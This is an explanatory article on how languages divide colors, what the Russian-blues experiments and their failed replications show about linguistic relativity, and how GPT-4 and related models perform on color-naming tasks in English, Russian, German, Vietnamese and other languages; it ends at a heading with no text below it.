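# Do Language Models Reproduce the Color Naming and Categories of Different Languages?

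## How do languages divide color differently, and how is it measured?

People can distinguish far more colors than any language has everyday names for, so every language groups many colors under each word, and the groupings differ between languages. English speakers call both a clear midday sky and a navy uniform *blue*. Russian speakers call the sky *goluboy* and the uniform *siniy*, and have no single everyday word for both. Paramei, Griber and Mylonas (2017), in *An online colour naming experiment in Russian using Munsell colour samples*, count both words among the twelve basic color terms of Russian, compared with eleven in English. Vietnamese uses one word, *xanh*, for the colors of both leaves and sky, as Jameson and Alvarado (2003) describe in *Differences in Color Naming and Color Salience in Vietnamese and English*. Speakers who want to be exact add a noun, as in *xanh la cay* (leaf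 green) or *xanh nuoc bien* (ocean blue).

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text in many languages. Since 2023, researchers have asked them to name colors, as anthropologists ask people. A model answering in Russian might separate *siniy* from *goluboy* where Russians do, or it might use one set of categories for every language, probably close to those of English, and only translate the labels. Reaction-time experiments suggest that the Russian words affect how fast speakers tell two blues apart, so researchers can also ask whether anything similar happens in a model beyond its choice of words. Answering these questions requires methods for mapping a color vocabulary and comparing two maps, which researchers developed for people.

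### The naming task

Researchers usually measure color naming with 330 standard color chips from the Munsell Color Company. Of these, 320 cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each at the highest saturation available, and the other ten run from white through gray to black. In the procedure Kay and Cook describe in *World Color Survey*, a fieldworker shows a speaker the chips one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, and asks for a short name for each. The fieldworker uses the answers to identify the basic color terms, "the smallest set of simple words with which the speaker can name any color." The speaker then sees the whole grid of chips at once and points to the best example of each term, which is called its focal color.

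Basic color terms have been hard to define. McCarthy, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Color Terminology Across Thousands of Languages*, list four traditional requirements. The term must be a single unit of meaning, which excludes *light blue*. It must not name a kind of another color, as *lavender* names a kind of purple, and it must not apply only to a narrow class of things, as *blond* does. Nearly all speakers must also know it and use it for much the same colors. Applied strictly, these rules leave Nahuatl with no basic terms, because its color words have an ending that means "color". After examining dictionary data from 2,491 languages and dialects, McCarthy and colleagues concluded that basicness is a matter of degree.

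To build a naming map, the researcher gives each chip the name that most speakers gave it. Chips that share a name form a region on the grid. *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception* (Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) maps the color names used by speakers of 22 languages. On the Vietnamese map, *xanh* covers 148 of the 330 chips. The map for one of the English-speaking groups has 90 blue chips and 81 green chips in a similar region. The Russian map has 30 chips of *siniy* and 30 of *goluboy*. These maps don't show how much speakers agreed, so a chip narrowly named *goluboy* looks the same as one that everyone called *goluboy*.

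Those speakers could type any single word, whereas the 103 British and 51 Russian participants in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) named each color from a fixed list of 15 names. The researchers got the list by asking OpenAI's GPT-4 to name 15 basic colors. They also asked the participants for basic color names, and the 15 most frequent answers shared 11 names with GPT-4's list in English and 12 in Russian. A fixed list spares researchers the work of merging misspellings and variants, but it cannot reveal a category that is missing from it. The choice of method seems to matter little for the Russian blues, since *siniy* covered 29 chips and *goluboy* 26 with the fixed list.

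The instructions matter much more for Vietnamese. Jameson and Alvarado let people name 110 printed samples in as many words as they wished. Among speakers who knew only Vietnamese, *xanh la cay* was the most common name for eight samples and *xanh nuoc bien* for four, but *xanh* alone was not among the nine names that ranked first for the most samples. In a companion analysis, *The Use of Modifying Terms in the Naming and Categorization*, Alvarado and Jameson (2002) warn that forcing one-word answers can make languages look more alike than they are. It can also make them look more different, because *xanh* alone hides the distinction between green and blue that Vietnamese speakers routinely make with a second word. A one-word map therefore shows which colors share a root word, and shouldn't be read as a list of the distinctions speakers care about.

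### What recurs and what varies

The modern debate began with Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's book *Basic Color Terms* (1969). They studied 20 languages and concluded that all basic color terms draw on eleven universal categories, and that languages acquire these terms in a partly fixed order: black and white, then red, then green and yellow, then blue, then brown, and finally purple, pink, orange and gray. Anthropologists objected that the sample was small, that Berlin and Kay had often questioned only one speaker per language, and that all the speakers lived around San Francisco and also knew English.

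In response, linguist-missionaries of SIL International collected color names and focal colors for the World Color Survey, starting in the late 1970s. They worked with speakers of 110 unwritten languages where those languages were spoken, averaging 24 speakers per language. A separate survey of about 900 speakers of some 116 Mesoamerican languages and dialects used nearly the same method, according to ColCat's *Robert E. MacLaury Color Survey*.

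Even with these data, a pattern that a researcher sees by eye may be an accident. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, therefore ran a statistical test, for which they needed a meaningful distance between colors. Munsell's system has none, so they converted the chips to a color space known as CIELAB. It gives each color a lightness L\* and two coordinates, a\* and b\*, that together fix its hue and saturation. Equal distances in this space look about equally different to the eye. In its simplest version, the color difference ΔE is the ordinary straight-line distance:

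$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

Two colors that differ by 3 in lightness, 4 in a\* and 12 in b\* thus have a ΔE of 13.

Kay and Regier represented each color word by the average position of its chips. For every word in every language, they measured the distance to the nearest word in each other language, then added up these distances. They also made 1,000 scrambled versions of the survey by rotating each language's words around the hue circle by a random angle, which preserves the spacing of words within each language but destroys any alignment between languages. The real total was smaller than all 1,000 scrambled totals, so languages do tend to place their words in the same regions. Those regions lie near colors such as those English speakers call red, yellow, green and blue. The tendency is not overwhelming, however, because the scrambled sets were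 on average only 1.14 times as spread out as the real one, as Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2013) note in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*.

Kay and Cook report that focal colors match even more closely across languages. Jameson and Alvarado's results fit poorly with the idea that these colors are special in perception. Their 110 samples included the centers of the familiar categories, but people agreed no more on names for those than for the rest. Jameson and Alvarado also listed the 16 samples with the most agreement in each of their three groups of speakers, and only five samples appeared on all three lists.

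Languages differ in how many basic color terms they have and in where the boundaries between colors fall. Kay and Maffi's *Green and Blue*, in the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), classifies 120 languages, of which 30 separate green from blue, 68 have one word for both, and another 15 have one word for green, blue and black. Vietnamese is like the majority in using one word for green and blue, which English separates. Almost all the languages in the World Color Survey lack words for pink and orange. Yet 83% of the survey's languages fit a single path of development, according to WALS's *Number of Non-Derived Basic Colour Categories*. One theory explains both the shared pattern and the variety as different ways to balance a simple vocabulary against accurate communication.

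Languages divide color in such similar ways that a model can agree with Russian speakers about most of the grid without having learned anything specific to Russian. The chips that Russian and English speakers categorize differently are therefore the informative ones for judging a model.

The World Color Survey is of limited use for that purpose because its languages had no writing, so models will have been trained on little text in them. The written languages that models handle best need newer data, most of which comes from the web. UW Interactive Data Lab's *The Many Languages, Many Colors Project* runs a survey that anyone can take. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the project's data for ten languages, after excluding languages with fewer than 30 valid descriptions, a low threshold. Much more data is available for Russian. In *Intergenerational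 differences in Russian color naming in the globalized era*, Griber, Mylonas and Paramei collected names for 606 colors from 1,927 speakers aged 16 to 98 and compared the generations.

In the newest of these experiments, *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan to name 18 shades of red, yellow and green in Kazakh, Russian or English. Participants named the expected hue in 74% of answers for highly saturated shades and 25% for dull ones. Apart from its grays, the Munsell grid holds only the most saturated chips, so it probably makes color naming look more orderly than it is for the colors of ordinary objects. The experiment is less informative about differences between languages, because 694 of the 975 usable answers were in Russian and the analysis pooled all three languages.

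### A score for comparing two maps

*Goluboy* has no exact English counterpart, so a comparison of maps cannot go word by word. The adjusted Rand index works with pairs of chips and ignores the labels. Take any two chips. The maps agree about them if both put the two under one name, or if both put them under different names. The share of all pairs on which the maps agree is the Rand index, RI. Since two random maps would also agree on many pairs, the adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected by chance, as Marjieh and colleagues set out:

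$$ARI = \frac{RI - RI_{rand}}{1 - RI_{rand}}$$

Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. For calculation by hand there is an equivalent form that needs only the pairs that share a name. Let *A* and *B* be the number of such pairs in each map, *n* the number that share a name in both, and *N* the number of all pairs:

$$ARI = \frac{n - AB/N}{(A+B)/2 - AB/N}$$

Suppose six chips run from green to blue. One speaker calls the first three green and the last three blue, which makes 3 + 3 = 6 pairs with a shared name. Another calls the first two green and the other four blue, which makes 1 + 6 = 7. Four pairs share a name for both speakers: the first two chips, and the three pairs among the last three chips. Six chips form 15 pairs, so we would expect 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs to share a name for both speakers by chance. The average of 6 and 7 is 6.5, so the adjusted Rand index is (4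 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32.

One disputed chip lowers the score that much because there are only six chips. If two speakers split 330 chips into halves and disagreed about a single chip at the boundary, they would score about 0.99. Real maps have ten or more categories, and small disagreements along every border add up. Even people who speak the same language score well below 1. Niedermann and colleagues recruited two separate groups for each of three languages, and the two groups' maps matched at 0.70 for English, 0.63 for Greek and 0.61 for Italian. When they split each language's answers in half and compared the halves, most languages scored between 0.61 and 0.80, but Japanese reached only 0.43 and Korean 0.42. The Japanese score may be low partly because the map treats green written in phonetic script and green written in Chinese characters as two categories.

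These numbers give a ceiling for any model, and the floor is surprisingly high. The Russian speakers' map matched the English one at 0.55, the Italian map at 0.59 and the Dutch at 0.70. A model that used the English speakers' map with Russian words swapped in would therefore score about 0.55 against Russian speakers. The index is also insensitive to distinctions among the blues. Going by the chip counts in the Russian map, merging *siniy* and *goluboy* into a single category and leaving every other chip unchanged would still give a score of about 0.93 against the original. Testing whether a model separates the two therefore requires examining the blue region directly, not just the overall score.

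### Giving a color to a language model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text in writing from many languages, and the same network handles all of them. A text-only model learns about *siniy* without seeing the color, from the text around the word, such as sentences about seas and ink, dictionaries and translations, and web pages that print color names beside color codes. Researchers give it a color as a hex code, which describes a screen color in six characters. Each pair of characters gives the amount of red, green or blue light, in that order, from 00 for none to FF for full, so pure blue is #0000FF. Marjieh and colleagues converted the 330 chips to hex codes and asked GPT-4 ten times which of the 15 names fitted each one, shuffling the list every time, first in English and then in Russian. The most frequent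 answers for the chips form a naming map, as they do with people.

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can be shown the color itself. Niedermann and colleagues sent GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, a picture containing only a square of the color. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines how six smaller models name 957 color samples. Showing a model the color tests something somewhat different from giving it a color code, because with a code the model depends on whatever its training text has linked to that string of characters. If the pages that pair codes with names are mostly in English, using a code may pull answers toward English categories even when the question is in another language.

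People show a similar pull. Jameson and Alvarado also asked Vietnamese speakers who knew English to name colors in Vietnamese. *Cam*, the word for both the fruit and the color orange, was their most common name for 15 samples. Among people who spoke only Vietnamese, it was the most common name for six, and they often called such colors a dark yellow. The bilingual speakers' names matched the English speakers' names on 49% of samples, compared with 29% for the monolingual group. A model that has read far more English than Vietnamese could likewise name colors in Vietnamese more as English speakers do.

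## What would show that a language shapes judgment as well as naming?

A Vietnamese speaker who learns English and starts calling a dark yellow *cam* has changed how they name colors, but may still see and compare them exactly as before. The idea that language affects more than naming is called linguistic relativity, or the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, after the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. People use these names for claims of very different strength.

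The weakest claim is that languages name things differently, which the naming maps establish and nobody disputes. The strongest is that a language limits what its speakers can think. *Our Language Affects What We See*, in Scientific American, reports that most scholars have rejected this claim. English speakers can understand *Schadenfreude* once somebody explains it, although they may think of it less often than Germans do. Researchers still debate a claim between these two, that speakers of different languages judge, remember or discriminate the same things differently. Such an influence, beyond the choice of words, is called a Whorfian effect.

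Much of the early evidence came from memory experiments. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a color briefly and then has to pick it out from a pair. According to the summary in *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, people usually do better when their language has different names for the two colors. English speakers have this advantage with a green and a blue, and speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, have it with colors on either side of a Berinmo category boundary.

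The psychologist Steven Pinker found such results banal. A participant may remember a color both as an image and as a word, which makes it easier to recall. Other experiments asked which two of three similar color chips belong together. That question has no right answer, so people may group the chips that share a name. Under either explanation, the words would not have changed how people see the colors.

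### The Russian blues experiment

*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) describes a task designed to meet these objections. Three blue squares appeared on a screen, one above and two below, and participants pressed a key to show which lower square was identical to the upper one. The question had a correct answer, and the squares stayed in view until the participant responded, so there was little to remember. The researchers measured response time, which people rarely adjust on purpose.

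The squares came from a series of 20 blues running from light to dark. In the harder trials the wrong square was two steps from the right one, and in the easier trials four steps. At the end, each Russian speaker sorted the 20 colors into *goluboy* and *siniy*, and each English speaker sorted them into light blue and dark blue. The researchers could then classify every trial by whether the two colors lay on the same side of the participant's own boundary or on opposite sides (or one of them was the boundary color itself).

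Everyone did the task three times. In one block they did nothing else. In another they silently rehearsed an eight-digit number, which occupies the part of the mind that handles words. In the third they kept in mind a pattern of four black squares on a grid, which is about as difficult but needs no words. After exclusions, 21 speakers of each language remained. Their mean response times in the harder trials, in milliseconds, were:

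| Second task | Russian speakers, across boundary | Russian speakers, same side | English speakers, across boundary | English speakers, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Grid pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

With no second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the colors had different Russian names than when they shared one. Remembering the grid pattern barely reduced this advantage, but rehearsing digits removed it and may have reversed it. English speakers had no reliable advantage in any block, and neither group had one in the easier trials.

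The Russian speakers' advantage vanished when they rehearsed digits, so Winawer and colleagues concluded that language acts during the task itself. If years of speaking Russian had permanently retuned the cells in the visual system that respond to blue, the advantage should have survived the rehearsal. Russian speakers apparently call up the words without being asked to, and the words help them decide. The experiment could not show whether the words feed back into early visual processing or only enter later, when the person chooses an answer.

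English speakers put the boundary between light and dark blue at step 8.6 on average, and Russian speakers put it at 8.7. English speakers can evidently make the distinction, which counts against the strongest version of Whorf's idea. Russian speakers have to make the distinction whenever they name a blue, and Winawer and colleagues suggest that this obligation turns it into a habit.

The statistical support is modest. The central result, that the digits reduced the advantage more for Russian speakers than for English speakers, had a p-value of 0.036. In the harder trials with no second task, Russian speakers were also less accurate when the colors fell on opposite sides of the boundary (87% correct) than when they fell on the same side (93%). They might have been trading accuracy for speed, but Winawer and colleagues found in further analyses that this could not explain the pattern.

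### Attempts to repeat it

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the version without a second task. They used only 15 of the original 20 blues because their calibrated monitor could not show the other five, but they showed each pair of colors 40 times, compared with four times in the study by Winawer and colleagues. They tested 17 Russian speakers and 18 fluent English speakers, 11 of them native speakers, in Aberdeen. The Russian speakers were no faster at telling apart two blues from opposite sides of the boundary than two from the same side.

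The Aberdeen participants had grown up with two languages, mostly Russian and Estonian or Lithuanian, which might have weakened the effect. So Martinovic and colleagues tested 20 people in Moscow who spoke only Russian or had learned English late. Again, the boundary between *siniy* and *goluboy* did not affect their speed.

The Moscow experiment also included the boundary between *goluboy* and green, where one would expect faster responses to pairs that cross it. Those responses did look faster, but the main statistical model showed no effect of the boundary, and the researchers traced the apparent advantage to slow responses to the bluer pairs. The task may therefore not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect of either boundary, which makes the lack of an effect for the two blues less informative.

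Martinovic and colleagues suspect that dark colors produced the original 2007 result. In Aberdeen, people took longer to tell two dark blues apart than two light ones. The pairs that straddle the boundary are in the middle of the series, while the same-side pairs include the darkest ones. Russian speakers in the 2007 experiment were also slower overall, by about 150 milliseconds, and slow responders tend to show exaggerated differences. The dark pairs could have raised the Russian speakers' average time for same-side pairs and made the boundary pairs look fast by comparison.

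This explanation does not easily account for the results when participants rehearsed digits. Russian speakers were slowest of all in that block, so the dark pairs should have produced an even larger apparent advantage, but the advantage disappeared. Martinovic and colleagues did not include a second task in either experiment, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the most informative part of the 2007 result.

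They did find a difference in naming. When each color was shown equally often, Russian speakers switched from *siniy* to *goluboy* over a narrower range of colors than English speakers did from dark blue to light blue. However, in Moscow, against a white background, the boundary between *siniy* and *goluboy* shifted toward lighter shades when more light blues were shown and toward darker shades when more dark blues were shown. The boundary between *goluboy* and green did not move. Russian speakers in Aberdeen also placed their *siniy*-*goluboy* boundary four or five steps darker than the Boston participants had, perhaps because the two laboratories used different backgrounds and ranges of color.

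Results from other experiments are also mixed. Martinovic and colleagues cite work on Korean, which has a boundary among its greens that English lacks. Korean speakers were no better at detecting the smallest visible differences across that boundary, but they were faster with differences that were easy to see. Several laboratories failed to reproduce a once prominent finding that such effects are stronger in the right half of the visual field, whose signals go first to the half of the brain that usually handles language.

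Martin Maier and Rasha Abdel Rahman found a more favorable result in an experiment described in Scientific American. Participants watched a rapid stream of shapes and looked for a semicircle and then a triangle. People often miss a second target that closely follows the first. Russian and Greek speakers, whose languages both separate light from dark blue, noticed the triangle more often when it and its background were light and dark blue than when they were light and dark green. German speakers, who have one word for blue, showed no such difference. Color was irrelevant to the task, so participants had little reason to name it.

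### A lasting change in vision?

The best-known evidence that language changes vision itself came from brain recordings. In *Unconscious effects of language-specific terminology on preattentive color perception*, Thierry, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2009) showed Greek and English speakers a stream of colored circles with an occasional square, and asked them to press a button for the squares. Now and then a circle changed from light to dark blue, or from light to dark green. The brain responds to an unexpected change within about a fifth of a second, even when the person is attending to something else. This response was larger for the blues than for the greens in Greek speakers, whose language calls light blue *ghalazio* and dark blue *ble*, but not in English speakers.

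Thierry (2016) argues in *Neurolinguistic Relativity* that this response begins before the brain can retrieve a word. On that view, years of using the Greek words had already changed speakers' perception, whereas Winawer and colleagues held that language intervenes during the task.

The brain evidence is now much weaker. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, repeated the experiment with the same colors and 27 Russian speakers. The response was no larger for the blues than for the greens, and the data favored no difference by about three to one. In a further experiment, a change from red to green produced no reliable response when the two colors were equally light and equally saturated, but it did when they also differed in lightness. A signal that can miss a change from red to green is a poor measure of color categories. The original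 experiment tested Greek speakers, so its result could still depend on something specific to Greek, though nobody has proposed what that would be.

Terry Regier, who worked on the statistical test of the World Color Survey, told Undark in *Scientists Probe an Enduring Question* that the evidence for linguistic relativity "doesn't replicate reliably." That seems fair for the Russian blues. The evidence that language permanently changes vision is weak. There is better evidence that words help during the task, but the experiment with the digits still needs to be repeated. A model that showed no effect at this boundary would therefore not clearly differ from Russian speakers.

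### Judging how alike two colors are

Greek speakers are also the usual example of language affecting judgments of similarity. Undark reports that they see light and dark blue as more different from each other than English speakers do. Thierry credits the finding to Athanasopoulos (2009), in *Cognitive representation of colour in bilinguals*, and to later work by Athanasopoulos and colleagues. The 2009 experiment compared monolingual English speakers with Greek speakers who also knew English. The Greek speakers' judgments of pairs of blues depended strongly on how available the Greek color words were in memory and on how long they had lived in an English-speaking country. The judgments therefore seem to depend on a person's current use of words, and "Greek speakers" is too broad a description of the people tested.

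An older comparison of English and Tarahumara speakers supports the same conclusion. Tarahumara, a language of Mexico, has one word for green and blue. Paul Kay and Willett Kempton found that English speakers exaggerated the difference between greens and blues, according to *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests*. Winawer and colleagues note that the difference between the groups weakened when the procedure kept people from using their normal naming strategy.

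Pinker's objection applies to all of this, since people may privately name the colors and then judge the names. Thierry told Undark that the objection is hard to rebut. *One Label or Two?* tests it with ordinary objects, which English and Japanese also divide differently. When people were asked to name the objects, language clearly affected their similarity ratings. Without that request the effect was smaller, but it persisted even when people attended to how the objects looked. Words can therefore influence a judgment without anyone mentioning them. Similarity ratings are weak evidence, though, of whether words also influence what people see.

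### Four tests for a model

The human experiments suggest four tests for a language model, each of which would show more than the one before.

The easiest test to pass is **different names**. A model passes if it divides colors differently when prompted in different languages, for example by using *siniy* and *goluboy* in Russian for colors it calls blue in English. It could do this with just a dictionary and a rule that light blues are *goluboy*.

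A more demanding test, **boundaries where speakers put them**, requires the model's naming map to match that of the language's speakers better than a translated English map would. The Russian blues are a poor case for this test because English speakers who have to split blue in two put the boundary almost exactly where Russians do. A model could therefore get the location right by translating "light blue" and "dark blue". Researchers should also check how consistently the model switches from one word to the other, and look at categories that are harder to translate. The human boundary moves with the background and the other colors on display, so a mismatch of a step or two means little. Asking about each color in a separate conversation at least keeps earlier colors from influencing the model's answer.

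**Different similarity judgments when no name is asked for** would be the first sign of something like a Whorfian effect. The researcher asks the model, in each language, to rate how alike two colors are. A lower rating in Russian for a *siniy* and a *goluboy* is not sufficient, because the model may give lower ratings in Russian for everything. The Greek experiments suggest a control: two greens that are equally far apart and share a name in both languages. If *s* is the rating, the effect of the Russian categories is

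$$E = (s_{English}^{blue} - s_{Russian}^{blue}) - (s_{English}^{green} - s_{Russian}^{green})$$

Suppose a model rates both pairs at 70 out of 100 in English, but in Russian rates the blues at 50 and the greens at 65. The rating for the blues fell by 20 points, of which 5 reflect a general drop, so *E* is 15. The model may still have named the colors before rating them. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the names may appear there. Asking for only a number keeps the names out of the output, but the network may still use them internally.

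The strongest test is whether the prompt's language changes the model's internal representations of color in a way that affects its behavior. Each color produces a pattern of activity inside the network, and researchers can measure whether the patterns for two blues are further apart when the prompt is in Russian. A difference alone is weak evidence, because any change of language alters the activity somehow. Researchers also need to alter the pattern directly and see whether the model's judgments change as predicted.

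A simulation by Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026), *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, shows what the internal part of such a result could look like. It used 16 networks modeled on areas of the human brain, which first learned two blues and two greens without labels. The researchers then copied each network and taught one copy a single word for both blues, as in English, and the other copy two words, as in Russian. The networks' activity for the two blues became more distinct with two words and more alike with one. This demonstrates that labels can reshape existing color representations, but not that they do so in people. The researchers also checked the simulation against the 2009 brain recordings of Greek speakers, but that check is less reassuring now that the repetition with Russian speakers has failed.

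### What a model lacks

Those simulated networks had representations of color before they had any words, and so do people. Undark describes experiments in which infants too young to talk grouped colors into five categories: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In people, a Whorfian effect is an influence of language on a perceptual system that works without it. A text-only language model has no such system, so language trivially shapes its judgments of color. It is still an open question whether those judgments depend on which language the model is using. A vision-language model comes closer to the human case, but developers often train its visual part on captioned images, in which case that part has not developed independently of language either.

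Models also have no reaction times in the human sense. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, however hard the question is, so a difficult pair of blues does not slow it down. Researchers can instead look at the probability the model gives to each possible answer, which may reveal a small preference that doesn't show in the final answer. The three-square task would not test knowledge of color if the squares were given as hex codes, because the model could simply match two identical strings of characters. The digit task has no obvious equivalent, because nobody knows of a second task that would interfere with a model's use of words without affecting the rest of its processing.

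Models are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can put the same question to the same network in two languages. This avoids the differences between groups of people. The two groups that Winawer and colleagues compared also differed in overall speed and, probably, in their experience with computers, and Greek and British participants had grown up in places where the sky looks different. But the network, like the Greek speakers in Britain, has learned both languages. If its judgments are the same in both, the Greek categories may have no effect on judgment, or English may have overridden them.

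## Do models name colors differently in different languages, as speakers do?

GPT-4 names colors differently in Russian, German and Vietnamese, and many of the differences resemble those between speakers. It is less clear whether GPT-4 puts the boundaries between colors where each language's speakers do, because the published scores might be much the same if it used the same color categories in every language and only translated their names. Most of the evidence is from 2023 and 2024 and covers GPT-4 and its predecessors, which are now several generations old.

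### English and Russian names from a fixed list

Marjieh and colleagues were the first to give language models the classic naming task, in a 2023 preprint that was published in a journal in 2024. They gave the 330 hex codes to GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, each time with the list of 15 names. If a model answered with a name that was not on the list, they asked again, up to ten times. The 103 British and 51 Russian participants chose from the same lists but saw colored squares on their own screens. On average, each chip received 19 human answers in English and 12 in Russian.

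The adjusted Rand indices between the models' maps and the speakers' maps were:

| Model | Asked in English, against English speakers | Asked in Russian, against Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Each newer model matched both groups better, and the models did almost as well in Russian as in English. But even GPT-4 fell well short of the agreement between human groups. The British participants' map matched two maps from an earlier laboratory study of American speakers at 0.73 and 0.75, although the Americans chose from a different list for one map and named the colors freely for the other. Marjieh and colleagues had no second group of Russian speakers, so the Russian score of 0.54 has no comparable human benchmark.

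Among the blues, GPT-4's most frequent name was *siniy* for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33. Russian speakers' most frequent name was *siniy* for 29 and *goluboy* for 26. The two words together cover nearly as many chips for GPT-4 (51) as for people (55), so GPT-4 probably uses *goluboy* for some medium blues that Russians call *siniy*. The difference of about ten chips is one or two rows of the grid, which is not a serious failure given how much Russian speakers' own boundary differed between laboratories.

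GPT-4 also divided the purples roughly as Russian speakers do. It chose *fioletovy* (violet) for 27 chips and *lilovy* (lilac) for 20, compared with 32 and 18 for people. But these counts don't show whether GPT-4 and people used each word for the same chips.

GPT-3.5 also separated light blue from dark blue in Russian. OpenAI trained that model without images, so text alone is enough to learn the distinction.

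The fixed list, which GPT-4 had supplied, made the task easier because the Russian version already included both *siniy* and *goluboy*. Russian speakers also named both when Marjieh and colleagues asked them for basic colors, with *siniy* their second most frequent answer and *goluboy* their ninth, so including both was fair. But a model that is given both words and has learned that *goluboy* means light blue will naturally use it for light blues. The list already divided blue into two categories, and GPT-4 only had to place the boundary between them.

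In their preprint, Marjieh and colleagues took the difference between GPT-4's Russian and English maps as support for the idea that language can reshape perception. In the article, they say that the language of the question may distort the model's representation of color, or that the model may have a single representation and name it differently in each language. The more cautious interpretation is right, because either explanation would produce the same naming maps.

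### Twenty-two languages without a list

Niedermann and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-4V and 2,280 speakers of 22 languages what one would normally call a color in everyday life. The question was professionally translated into each language, and any single word was allowed except a compound. The speakers had all grown up with only one language, and each named 50 randomly chosen color chips. GPT-4 received the colors as hex codes and answered 50 times per chip in every language. GPT-4V received pictures but answered only once per chip, because OpenAI limited the number of queries.

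The researchers considered it possible that a model trained on text from all over the world would have a single way of dividing colors. Its maps would then look much alike in every language. To compare vocabularies, they used a measure that gives little weight to names with only a few chips. If $p_i$ is the share of chips that carry name $i$, the effective number of names is

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

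Two names count as 2 if each covers half the grid, but as only 1.4 if one covers 90% and the other 10%.

By this measure, people used 8.5 names on average, and both models used significantly more. GPT-4 tended to use more names in languages whose speakers use more, but the correlation was only 0.39, so the number of names speakers use accounts for about 15% of the variation in the number GPT-4 uses. With only 25 groups of speakers, the correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.68.

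GPT-4's names overlapped with the speakers' names by 59% on average. In most languages, people and GPT-4 also used the shared names with similar frequency (correlations between 0.44 and 0.90), but the correlation was 0.32 for Dutch and 0.06 for Arabic. GPT-4's additional names were often rare in ordinary text. One group of English speakers used ten names for the whole grid, while GPT-4 used 21, including *bronze*, *burgundy* and *maroon*. Niedermann and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 has learned mainly from written text and has not learned which words suit everyday conversation.

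In German, for example, GPT-4's map has 18 names, while the speakers' map has 13. The largest names on the speakers' map are *grün* (green), with 87 chips, and *blau* (blue), with 71. The largest on GPT-4's map is *türkis* (turquoise), with 55 chips, compared with 42 for *blau* and 38 for *grün*. The speakers' map has no chips named *türkis*. Ten of GPT-4's names also appear on the speakers' map, and the other eight, including *oliv* (olive), *pflaume* (plum) and *burgunder* (burgundy), cover 128 chips, or 39% of the grid. The effective number of names is 12.8 for GPT-4's map and 8.0 for the speakers' map.

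In Vietnamese, the two maps are much closer. The speakers' map has ten names and GPT-4's has eleven, with nine in common. *Xanh* covers 148 chips for the speakers and 140 for GPT-4, and the effective number of names is 5.8 for the speakers and 6.5 for GPT-4. In German, GPT-4 divided 140 chips among *türkis*, *blau*, *grün* and *mint*.

GPT-4 clearly did not give the same map in every language, but the Vietnamese result is weaker evidence than it looks because the instructions asked for one word. Vietnamese speakers distinguish green from blue with a second word, and Niedermann and colleagues discarded every answer that contained a space. A model could therefore produce much the same map by keeping the English categories, translating *green* and *blue* into Vietnamese, and giving only the first word of each translation, which is *xanh* for both.

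Korean is a better test because its everyday word for yellowish green, *yeondu*, is not a shortened form of a longer name. *Yeondu* covers six chips on the speakers' map and seven on GPT-4's, which is a good match but on very few chips. The rest of the Korean comparison shows a weaker match, with 16 names for the speakers and 24 for GPT-4. The speakers' map is also one of the least reliable in the study.

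The procedure may also have biased GPT-4 toward English. Before each question, the researchers gave it general instructions in English, which told it to answer in the user's language. Its maps might have differed more between languages if these instructions had been in the same language as the question.

### Turquoise and gold across languages

GPT-4's errors offer another clue. If it had learned each language's categories separately, one would expect it to depart from the speakers in different ways in different languages. Some of its departures recur, as the maps from Niedermann and colleagues show:

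| Language | Names on speakers' map | Names on GPT-4's map | Turquoise chips on GPT-4's map | Gold chips on GPT-4's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 13 | 18 | 55 | 21 |
| Arabic | 18 | 21 | 27 | 14 |
| Korean | 16 | 24 | 24 | 7 |
| Vietnamese | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The Korean figure for turquoise counts *cheongnok*, or blue-green. None of the four speakers' maps has a turquoise or a gold region. GPT-4 seems to use gold partly in place of yellow. In German, it called no chips yellow, while speakers called 14 yellow. In Arabic, it called only three yellow, while speakers called 18 yellow. Its English map has *gold* but no *yellow*. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 also overused *turquoise* when choosing from the fixed list, picking it for 46 chips where people picked it for 15.

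Vietnamese looks like an exception, but its vocabulary would hide both habits. *Xanh* includes turquoise, and *vàng* means both yellow and gold.

These repeated errors suggest, but do not prove, that GPT-4 divides part of the color space in one way and translates the resulting color names. Shops and design websites use words for turquoise and gold in many languages, so GPT-4 could have learned the same habit separately in each. It may also rely on web pages that pair hex codes with color names, since Marjieh and colleagues found that its naming got worse when they gave it CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes.

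### The missing comparison

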